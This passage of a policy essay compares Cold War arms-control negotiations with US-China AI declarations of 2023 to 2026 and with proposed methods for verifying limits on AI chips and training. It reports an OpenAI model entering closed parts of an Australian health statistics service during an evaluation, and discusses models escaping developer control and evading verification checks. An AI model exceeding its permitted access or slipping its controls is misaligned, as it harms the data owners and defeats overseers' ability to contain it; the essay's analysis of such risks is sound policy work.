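The model fits other cases less well. The limited test ban was as easy to monitor in 1959, when Khrushchev rejected it, as in 1963. The model also does not explain the disputes over a few extra test-ban inspections or over sampling in North Korea, which would have done little to expose weapon sites. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible after a similar proposal to freeze both sides' forces failed in 1964. But a freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large Soviet disadvantage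 that had mostly disappeared by 1972, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of satellites.

This reasoning also risks being somewhat circular, because the severity of the trade-off depends on who judges it. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders came to think their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders then valued the secrets of their missile bases less, even though the bases were as secret as before. The model does not explain why their view changed when it did.

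### Lasting agreements and hard bargaining

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state makes an offer that the other can only accept or reject, so nobody holds out for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, focuses on holding out. He was responding to earlier scholars who compared arms control to a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. If the players expect to meet many more times, each can deter the other by threatening to cheat in return, so these scholars concluded that a long future together makes cooperation easier.

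Fearon objects that there are always many possible agreements, and states have to choose one before they can enforce it. If they expect the agreement to last, its terms matter more, so each side has more reason to wait for better ones. Expecting a long future can therefore delay an agreement, even though it also makes the agreement enforceable.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 a year and an equal split gives each side 5. One government thinks it could get 6 by holding out, but it would lose 5 for each year of delay. If the deal will last three years, the better terms would add only 3 in all, less than the government would lose by waiting a year, so it should sign at once. If the deal will last thirty years, they would add 30, and the government could gain by waiting if the delay is less than six years. If its rival makes the same calculation, both may wait.

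Fearon finds this reasoning in a memorandum that the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote in June 1955. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. Fearon accepts that monitoring problems held back arms control in the 1950s, but thinks the dispute over terms mattered more. By the time of the 1972 agreements, both sides could monitor each other's launchers well enough, and the main arguments were about which missiles to count and at what levels to limit them.

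This helps to explain why the 1962 drafts failed. A programme to abolish all national armed forces would have fixed the two powers' relative positions for good, and each had reason to refuse an order of cuts that favoured the other. But the test ban, the space treaty and the INF Treaty had no end date either, and governments signed all three. The expected length of an agreement seems to matter only when its terms divide something valuable. Neither side had much to lose in space, and the INF ban left the negotiators no ratio of missiles to argue over. Fearon also admits that his specific prediction is hard to test, because it is difficult to measure how much leaders care about the future.

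His evidence from trade talks suggests that deadlines work better when negotiators cannot move them. Negotiators routinely ignored the deadlines they set themselves. In the Kennedy Round of tariff cuts, which ended in 1967, the decisive concessions came just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress ran out. The arms talks followed a similar pattern. START missed its target date by three years, and North Korea handed over its declaration almost six months late. But nobody could move the date of Reagan's departure from office, which Yakovlev mentioned when he urged Gorbachev to offer a separate missile treaty in 1987.

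### Did the governments want an agreement?

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), John Spanier and Joseph Nogee attributed the failures to gamesmanship. They argued that each side made attractive proposals containing a "joker", at least one term that the other side could not accept. When the other side refused, the proposer could blame it for blocking disarmament. The drafts of 1962 fit this description. The Soviet plan would have closed every foreign base in the first stage, and the American plan would have opened the remaining Soviet forces to inspection.

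Records from the 1950s show that the suspicion was sometimes justified. At a meeting of senior officials to review American policy, described in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955), one official said the Defense Department's position was that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. According to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, the disarmament proposals of both powers in the 1950s and 1960s were "largely nonnegotiable", and neither government put diplomacy ahead of its military position.

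The near-agreement of May 1955 offers a rare chance to test whether the rivals were sincere. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not want a treaty at the time. This supports the charge that Washington was insincere, but the episode also shows that talks could produce real concessions, which we would not expect if they were purely propaganda.

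Soviet conduct that year was mixed. Clemens and Griffiths record that at the July summit Bulganin dropped the demand to close foreign bases within two years but added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the armed forces of smaller countries. Like the demand on bases, the new limit was a condition meant to make the West reject the proposal. It was aimed at West Germany, which was planning an army of 500,000.

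Fearon reads the American documents differently from Evangelista. In Fearon's reading, Dulles expected the Soviet Union to tire first and the United States to get better terms as a result; he did not think every possible agreement was worse than an arms race. From outside, a government waiting for a better offer looks much like one that wants no agreement. Its response when a rival accepts its terms is more revealing. In 1955 the United States responded by withdrawing its earlier positions. In 1987, when Moscow accepted inspections at any time and place, American officials decided they could not accept their own proposal, but they negotiated a narrower one and signed the treaty.

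Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states use arms control to disarm, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage, and that policymakers have usually pursued more than one of these aims at once. His example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds the motive of containing challenges to the two powers' joint dominance of world politics. This motive fits the non-proliferation treaty, which placed most of its burden on other countries.

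Insincerity explains the pattern in the comparison table poorly unless governments were sincere about some subjects and not others. Kennedy and Khrushchev were in power both when the 1962 drafts stalled and when their governments signed the test ban the next year. Gromyko, as foreign minister, defended the failed Soviet disarmament plan in 1962 and negotiated the test ban in 1963. If these governments were sincere only about measures that required little of them, then how much a measure required explains most of the difference. Bloomfield and colleagues could not determine whether Moscow was sincere in the Khrushchev years, because fear of nuclear war gave it a reason both to want arms control and to appear conciliatory without accepting serious inspection.

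### Domestic politics and ratification

The two-thirds rule in the US Senate lets 34 of 100 senators defeat a treaty. The test ban and the space treaty passed easily, but SALT II never reached a vote, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban by 51 votes to 48. Among the cases in the comparison table, ratification directly decided the outcome only for SALT II. The disarmament programme of the 1960s and the North Korean agreement failed long before any legislature could reject them.

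Ratification also affects negotiations, because negotiators anticipate it. Kennedy's officials knew that conservative senators wanted strict inspection of underground tests, which made it harder to accept three inspection visits a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cannot veto a treaty, but they testify before Congress, so presidents bargain with them too. Evangelista thinks such pressures explain much of the American reluctance in the 1950s, and he criticises theories that treat each government as a single actor. When Eisenhower decided in 1960 to propose ending the production of bomb material, the idea faced powerful domestic opposition, according to the National Security Archive.

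Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents matter mainly because of the trade-off. If inspectors could go anywhere without revealing military secrets, a president could satisfy even the most suspicious senator. This is a persuasive account of opposition from senators who worry about cheating, but not of opposition from those who want to keep the weapon or who refuse for other reasons to approve a treaty with a particular government, as many did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

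Domestic change can also make agreement easier. According to a New Books Network summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can lead adversaries to cooperate. Gorbachev's rise to power fits this well. He had no independent legislature to persuade, but he had to overcome opposition from the KGB and the military before he could accept inspectors.

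### Informal agreements and the withdrawals of 1991

If ratification is an obstacle, governments can make an informal agreement instead of a treaty. Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that informal agreements are quicker to make and easier to change, attract less attention, and don't need a legislature's consent. He also thought they were less reliable, because a government stakes more of its reputation on keeping a treaty.

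In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe agreements by how strongly they oblige a state, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to an outside body. They argue that an agreement weaker on any of these counts restricts a government less, so it is useful when rivals cannot foresee the consequences of a promise and want to learn from experience before they commit themselves further.

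The best example of rivals reducing their arsenals without a treaty came in the autumn of 1991. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who would control thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to respond in kind. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, on 5 October. START, by comparison, had taken more than five years to negotiate. By the summer of 1992 the United States had withdrawn its ground-launched nuclear weapons from Europe, and Russia had brought the Soviet short-range weapons back from the other former republics.

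There was no ratification vote and no inspection. Inspecting these weapons would have been very difficult, since both sides kept them at military bases and an artillery shell is much smaller than a missile. A treaty would probably have faced the same trade-off as every earlier negotiation, and it would have come too late to deal with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Acting quickly without a treaty had drawbacks, however. No foreign inspector ever confirmed how many weapons Russia destroyed. In 2023 Russia said it had begun moving short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus, and the US Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for use at sea. Neither government had to give notice or withdraw from a treaty first.

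Earlier informal arrangements have a similar record. The testing moratorium of 1958 lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union broke it, and SALT II guided both governments without ratification. In 1964 the two powers made parallel announcements that they would reduce production of bomb material, which Bloomfield and colleagues include among the limited measures of the Khrushchev years. These arrangements worked while each side wanted to take the step anyway, or could quickly see and answer a breach. Treaties can end too, as the INF Treaty did in 2019, though its legal force made the end slower and more public. Until 2001, its inspectors also gave each side evidence of what the other was doing.

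### Design features that the cases support

In the table below, "strong" means several cases support a feature and at least one close comparison shows the same governments failing without it. "Moderate" means several cases fit but another explanation is plausible, and "weak" means only one or two cases support the feature.

| Feature | Support | Complication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit something each side can observe for itself | Test ban, SALT II, interwar battleships | The limited test ban was observable in 1959 but came only in 1963 | Strong |
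| Leave out a dispute if the treaty can work without settling it | Test ban, non-proliferation treaty | The activity left out may continue or grow, as underground testing did | Strong |
| Settle essential inspection rules before announcing success or making the main concessions | INF, with 1961 and North Korea as failures | The failed agreements may have lacked support for other reasons | Moderate |
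| Separate the measure from wider demands | Outer space, INF, START | Dropping a demand may be a sign that a government already wants a deal | Moderate |
| Design inspection to reveal little beyond compliance | INF, non-proliferation treaty | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | Moderate |
| Leave each side enough forces that hidden cheating matters little | Outer space, INF, START | This limits how far disarmament can go | Moderate |
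| Match small, visible and reversible steps | North Korea in 2007 | The process stopped when it reached a harder step | Weak |
| Compensate states that bear more of the burden | Non-proliferation treaty | India still refused to sign, and North Korea left | Weak |

The best comparison comes from Moscow in July 1963. Within two weeks, the same negotiators failed to agree on a ban that covered underground tests but agreed on one that left them out. Their countries' leaders, military forces and relations had not changed in the meantime. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors and the hardest dispute, but it also let each side keep developing weapons. The comparison therefore supports the importance of the first two features, but it does not show which mattered more, or whether the treaty appealed mainly because it restricted each side so little.

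The timing makes it hard to judge whether separating measures from wider demands helped produce agreements. Moscow stopped linking the space ban to American bases in 1963, the INF Treaty to strategic arms and missile defence in 1987, and START to missile defence in 1989. A treaty or binding draft did not always follow at once, but each time agreement came much faster once Moscow dropped the link. Yakovlev's advice in 1987 suggests that Moscow separated the issues partly to get an agreement, not only because one was already near.

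### How far eight cases can be trusted

With eight cases and at least four explanations, one can find some support for almost any theory. The cases are also not independent. Gromyko offered to ban nuclear weapons in space six weeks after the test ban, and the START negotiators used the INF inspection rules as a model. Seven of the eight cases concern the same two powers, both of which had large nuclear arsenals and decades of experience negotiating with each other.

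CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) compares Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which failed, with the testing moratorium, which worked for a time, and the NATO nuclear-sharing compromise that led to the non-proliferation treaty. Including both failures and successes is better than studying treaties alone, but the sample is still too small to be treated as representative. An analysis in War on the Rocks uses a broader range of cases and finds that states have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calmer periods, which weakens any claim that good relations must come first.

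Whether an agreement counts as a success also depends on the outcome measured. SALT II failed if the measure is Senate approval, but both sides largely followed it for six years. The non-proliferation treaty can be counted as a success even though its disarmament clause has not led to a disarmament treaty.

Fearon identifies a further problem that studying more treaties would not solve. Governments rarely begin serious talks on an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so the hardest cases may leave no negotiating record. When they do negotiate, they may choose only limits they already know how to enforce. Enforcement then looks easy in the treaties that were concluded, and bargaining over terms looks like the main obstacle, even if fear of cheating ruled out deeper agreements before anyone proposed them.

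## What the United States and China have declared about AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have never signed a treaty on AI. Since November 2023 they have joined several international statements on AI, announced talks with each other, and described what their presidents agreed in private. None of this legally binds either country or limits what it may build. Some commitments are more specific than others, and the two governments do not always describe them the same way.

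### Bletchley and the General Assembly

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks and to build "respective risk-based policies", which left each government free to write its own.

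The declaration defined the AI it covered as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It dates from November 2023, and models that anyone can download now meet that standard, so the definition no longer distinguishes the most advanced models from the rest.

Each country then took a resolution to the UN General Assembly. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American text, resolution 78/265, which calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese text, resolution 78/311, on helping poorer countries develop AI. The Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Beijing could use against American limits on chip exports. Each country supported the other's resolution. Both texts exclude military AI and are only recommendations,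 like the Assembly's disarmament resolutions of 1959 and 1961.

### Geneva, Lima and Busan

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier. They published no joint text. The White House said its delegation had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing said its delegation had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

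Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting, and it is still the most specific thing they have jointly said about AI.

The statement required little of either side. The United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and outsiders cannot inspect a country's nuclear command system to check whether a human makes the decision. The statement also covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to choose. A human would still control the decision, but the machine would have supplied nearly all the information behind it.

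The two countries agreed on less in 2025. In February, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris and the United States refused to. President Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October and agreed on a truce over tariffs and rare earths. Xi mentioned AI among several subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, including money laundering and infectious disease, but the White House's list of results contained no commitment on AI.

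### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), he and Xi agreed there that their governments would start talks on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum at Stanford University, were more doubtful, seeing "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

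The first session took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two sides had held it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was therefore the chief American negotiator. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

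Using the trade talks to discuss AI was practical because the teams already knew each other and met often. It also meant that AI was negotiated alongside tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, so either side could hold back on one subject to gain on another. Similar links delayed the bans on weapons in space and on intermediate-range missiles until Moscow dropped the links. There is no public evidence that either government has yet made AI safety conditional on trade.

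Both governments had been hostile to restricting AI that month. A researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic had set off a debate about the risks, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all called for stricter regulation. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called the warnings "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. But when Xi met Trump on 24 September, Xi said that the two sides could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

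### The two texts of September 2026

The two governments published separate accounts of what the presidents had agreed. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese text.

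| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
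| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |

The sentences are so alike that officials probably worked from a shared draft. The difference over dates is small, although "by November" would also have allowed a meeting in October.

The difference over names could become more serious. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an order replacing it with "super intelligence" in US government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that China had agreed to the new term. Nothing in Beijing's own text indicates this. When Bessent spoke in New York in November about a dialogue on "superintelligence", Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported it as a dialogue on "artificial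 intelligence".

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but AI developers normally use the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found in December that the term's meaning was still causing confusion and that some agencies had kept the old term. For now the difference is only a matter of labels, but if a future agreement restricted "SI" without defining it, a government could argue that its newest model was exempt because it fell short of superintelligence. McCloy raised the same problem with the term "small arms" in 1961.

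### The incident channel

Neither text defines an incident or specifies who would staff the channel, how quickly a government must report, or what the other government should do with the report. By contrast, the agreement that set up the 1963 hotline specified the circuits and equipment.

In his New York speech on 10 November, as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". He also said the channel would be for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would report incidents involving its own models. It also notes that China's summary listed none of the work on testing and human authority, so these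 details describe what Washington expected, not necessarily what Beijing had accepted.

An incident in June 2026 shows how much remains undecided. An OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public, during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have had to report the incident under Bessent's description, because the model was American. But officials could also have decided that it was not serious, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. They might not even have known about it, because a company ran the model and the September texts do not require companies to tell their governments anything.

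If Washington had stayed silent and Beijing had found the intrusion itself, Chinese officials could have taken it for an American cyberattack. The channel is supposed to reduce the risk of such mistakes. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for notice and response, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

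An alert also reveals more to a rival than a hotline message does. A government that reports that its model has escaped its controls discloses that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and that its developer could not contain it. Governments may therefore use the channel mainly for incidents the other side has already noticed or soon would. This would still help prevent misreadings, but it would give little warning of incidents that had stayed hidden.

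### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They issued no joint statement on AI, and accounts of what they agreed differ.

Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. This was a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. But he also said on the day of the meeting that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

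Bessent was more specific the next day, saying in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

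A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision is different from a rule that covers only the launch of major operations. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Such a gun may break the first rule each time it fires. The second rule allows it, and also allows a drone that picks its own targets once a commander has started the attack. Bessent did not explain what counted as major or as involvement. Someone who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved but may not be in control.

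In the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military operations or guardrails. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

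Beijing has publicly supported human control of AI in general, and in 2024 it affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Its account of the Shenzhen meeting does not confirm Bessent's claim that this commitment to human control now extends to other major military actions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

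Bessent may still be right. Official accounts of summits are short and leave things out, and Xi could well have accepted the principle in conversation, since it is so close to what he says in public. But the disputes over test-ban inspections in 1962 and sampling in North Korea in 2008 show the risk of relying on one side's account of a conversation.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

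Under the September texts, another exchange was due in November. Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but by 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting mentions no separate session on AI, and it is unclear whether officials held one that month.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to dominate, and they are expected to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of their trade truce, according to the AsiaOne report. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither article mentions a planned agreement on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs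 said the two armed forces had also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but did not link it to AI.

### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip for the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which made chip sales to China even more sensitive in Washington.

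American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three US security agencies similarly accused six named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

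Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among many Chinese commentators that more American restrictions will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. Some argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were many years behind.

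The presidents met despite these disputes, so the talks can evidently survive a good deal of hostility. But the disputes limit what the talks can cover. An American company that believes Chinese rivals are copying its models will not want its government to tell Beijing how those models are tested, since the tests reveal what the models can do. Chinese officials also have reason for caution, because Washington could use what it learns about Chinese models to decide which chips to restrict next. Bessent argues that restrictions and safety talks are compatible. He called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use, and said that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of major military operations. His argument is plausible for a general rule about military command, but much less so for exchanges about the models themselves.

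### Comparison with the Agreed Principles

Geneva and Busan produced no commitment on AI. The table sets out the others, with the 1961 principles in the last row.

| Commitment | Defines its terms? | Names something others can check? | Sets a date? | Provides for verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023: work on frontier risks | Loosely | No | A further meeting in 2024 | No |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Partly | No | No deadline for states' conduct | No |
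| Lima, 2024: human control of nuclear use | No | No, command systems are secret | No | No |
| Beijing and Washington, 2026: a dialogue | No | Only whether it meets | November 2026 | No |
| Washington, 2026: an incident channel | No | Only whether it exists | No | No |
| Shenzhen, 2026: "minimum guardrails", according to Trump | No | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen, 2026: humans in major military actions, according to Bessent | No | No | No | No |
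| Agreed Principles, 1961 | Partly | Yes: forces, bases, weapons and military budgets | Time limits for each stage, lengths not set | Yes, by international inspectors, with retained forces in dispute |

The only promises in the US and Chinese statements on AI that an outsider could check are promises to hold talks. Both governments could keep these promises while building and deploying any AI system they liked.

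McCloy and Zorin produced a single text for both governments. It listed what the parties would abolish, required a review after each stage and gave inspectors a right of access. The two men also knew exactly where they disagreed, which was over the inspection of retained forces. Washington and Beijing have not reached that point on AI. They are closer to where the United States and the Soviet Union were in March 1961, when the two governments told the General Assembly only that they would exchange views.

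A brief declaration can still lead to a treaty. The General Assembly's 1963 resolution on weapons in space was short, provided for no inspections and bound nobody, but it became part of a treaty just over three years later. It named a specific act, putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit, so everyone knew what states were supposed to refrain from. The Lima statement comes closest to this because it identifies one decision that a machine must not make, whether to use nuclear weapons, while the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not identify any act.

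The vagueness of the AI statements gives them one advantage over the 1961 text: the two governments promised so little that they did not postpone any dispute they must settle before the statements can work. The incident channel could begin operating while they still disagree about chips, distillation and what to call the technology.

### A useful start or little substance

Those who see a useful start mostly point to regular meetings. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level talks, military contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would not depend only on the two presidents. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that easier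 subjects such as farm trade could produce results first and build trust. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that AI cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could delay even these.

The sceptics say the texts omit details. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in September and called the Chinese statement "light on details". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, and nearly two months later EconoTimes found the question still unanswered. LaRoche raises the more serious objection that an alert could make a crisis worse if the other side misunderstands it.

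The two groups disagree less than it seems. Wang does not claim that the September texts restrain anyone, and LaRoche's criticism assumes that a working channel would be worth having. They disagree about whether the missing parts will follow. Bessent's remarks give some reason to think they will. By November he was describing pre-release testing and serious incidents, which the September texts had not mentioned, though only the American side had described them.

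The pace of the talks partly supports the sceptics. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, McCloy and Zorin agreed on eight principles less than six months after the announcement of talks. Trump and Xi had just over six months between Beijing and Shenzhen and met three times on friendly terms, but published no shared definition of an incident. However, McCloy and Zorin never got their treaty despite their faster progress. Biden's officials held only one round of talks, so a second round of the current dialogue would go further than they did.

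## What a binding US-China AI agreement would need

The disputes that stopped the disarmament treaty of the 1960s would return in negotiations over any treaty limiting frontier AI. American and Soviet negotiators argued over the weapons a state might be hiding, the secrets inspectors would learn while looking for them, and the order of the cuts. With AI, the disputes would be over undeclared chips, the exposure of secrets that include the models themselves, and who slows down first. The United States and China would also need a rule precise enough to check. So far, the only checkable commitments in their statements are promises to hold talks.

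### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised ones and a few companies control the supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, points out in its *Summary* of a draft treaty that Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data centres are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat.

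Knowing what the chips are doing is much harder. A company can use the same chips to train a new model, test it or serve it to customers. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can judge against objective standards. Inspectors could use a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one, but no instrument can predict whether an AI model will do harm.

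Most proposals therefore limit something measurable, usually the number of calculations used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as a substitute for an ideal agreement, which might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe. Researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such an argument. A limit on calculations also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

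*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. Inspectors would first confirm that a government trained and used its models as it declared, and that the models pass the agreed tests. They would then look for undeclared work, both in known data centres and in secret ones. The plan has six largely independent layers of checks, so that one could catch what another missed.

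| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the chips' suppliers | Simple versions are common, but a treaty would need much stronger ones |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Early pilots |
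| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals to check that the declared work adds up | An operator might disguise the work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Those who know may be few and loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
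| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Long used for weapons |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect a determined state could get round the first three layers until research advances. IFP, a Washington think tank, concluded in August 2026 that none of the technical methods was mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives a more hopeful assessment, though Amodo builds verification hardware. Amodo is preparing a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its devices and publish the results, including the failures.

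A spot check shows how some of these parts could fit together. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* works roughly as follows:

1. Network taps record the data moving between chips, and the operator commits to the records so that it cannot change them later.
2. Inspectors choose a few records at random.
3. A computer with no outside connection examines those records.
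4. The computer reports whether they match what the operator declared, and nothing else.

If a data centre has 1,000 records and the operator has falsified 20, inspectors who check 100 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. As with the zones of 1962, the method works because the cheat does not know where the inspectors will look. It also has the same gap, since it cannot detect cheating at a data centre that has no taps.

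In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers set out a joint approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three types of verification, whose mechanisms they say vary in maturity. Roughly speaking, oversight-based verification relies on auditors and official bodies, proof-based verification on mathematical or computed evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on devices in chips and data centres. Oversight is the furthest along. The United Nations (2025) reports that the European Union, the United States and China already have audits and reporting rules for AI developers, but warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Infrastructure-based verification has reached the pilot stage. The most ambitious proofs, which would confirm a calculation without revealing any of its data, are still too immature for the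 spot-check design to rely on.

The 1958 Geneva scientists' agreement on detecting nuclear tests broke down within months over American data that Soviet scientists could not check. Joint research would make such a dispute less likely between China and the United States, because engineers from both countries would have tested the same verification devices and tried to defeat them.

### Undeclared chips

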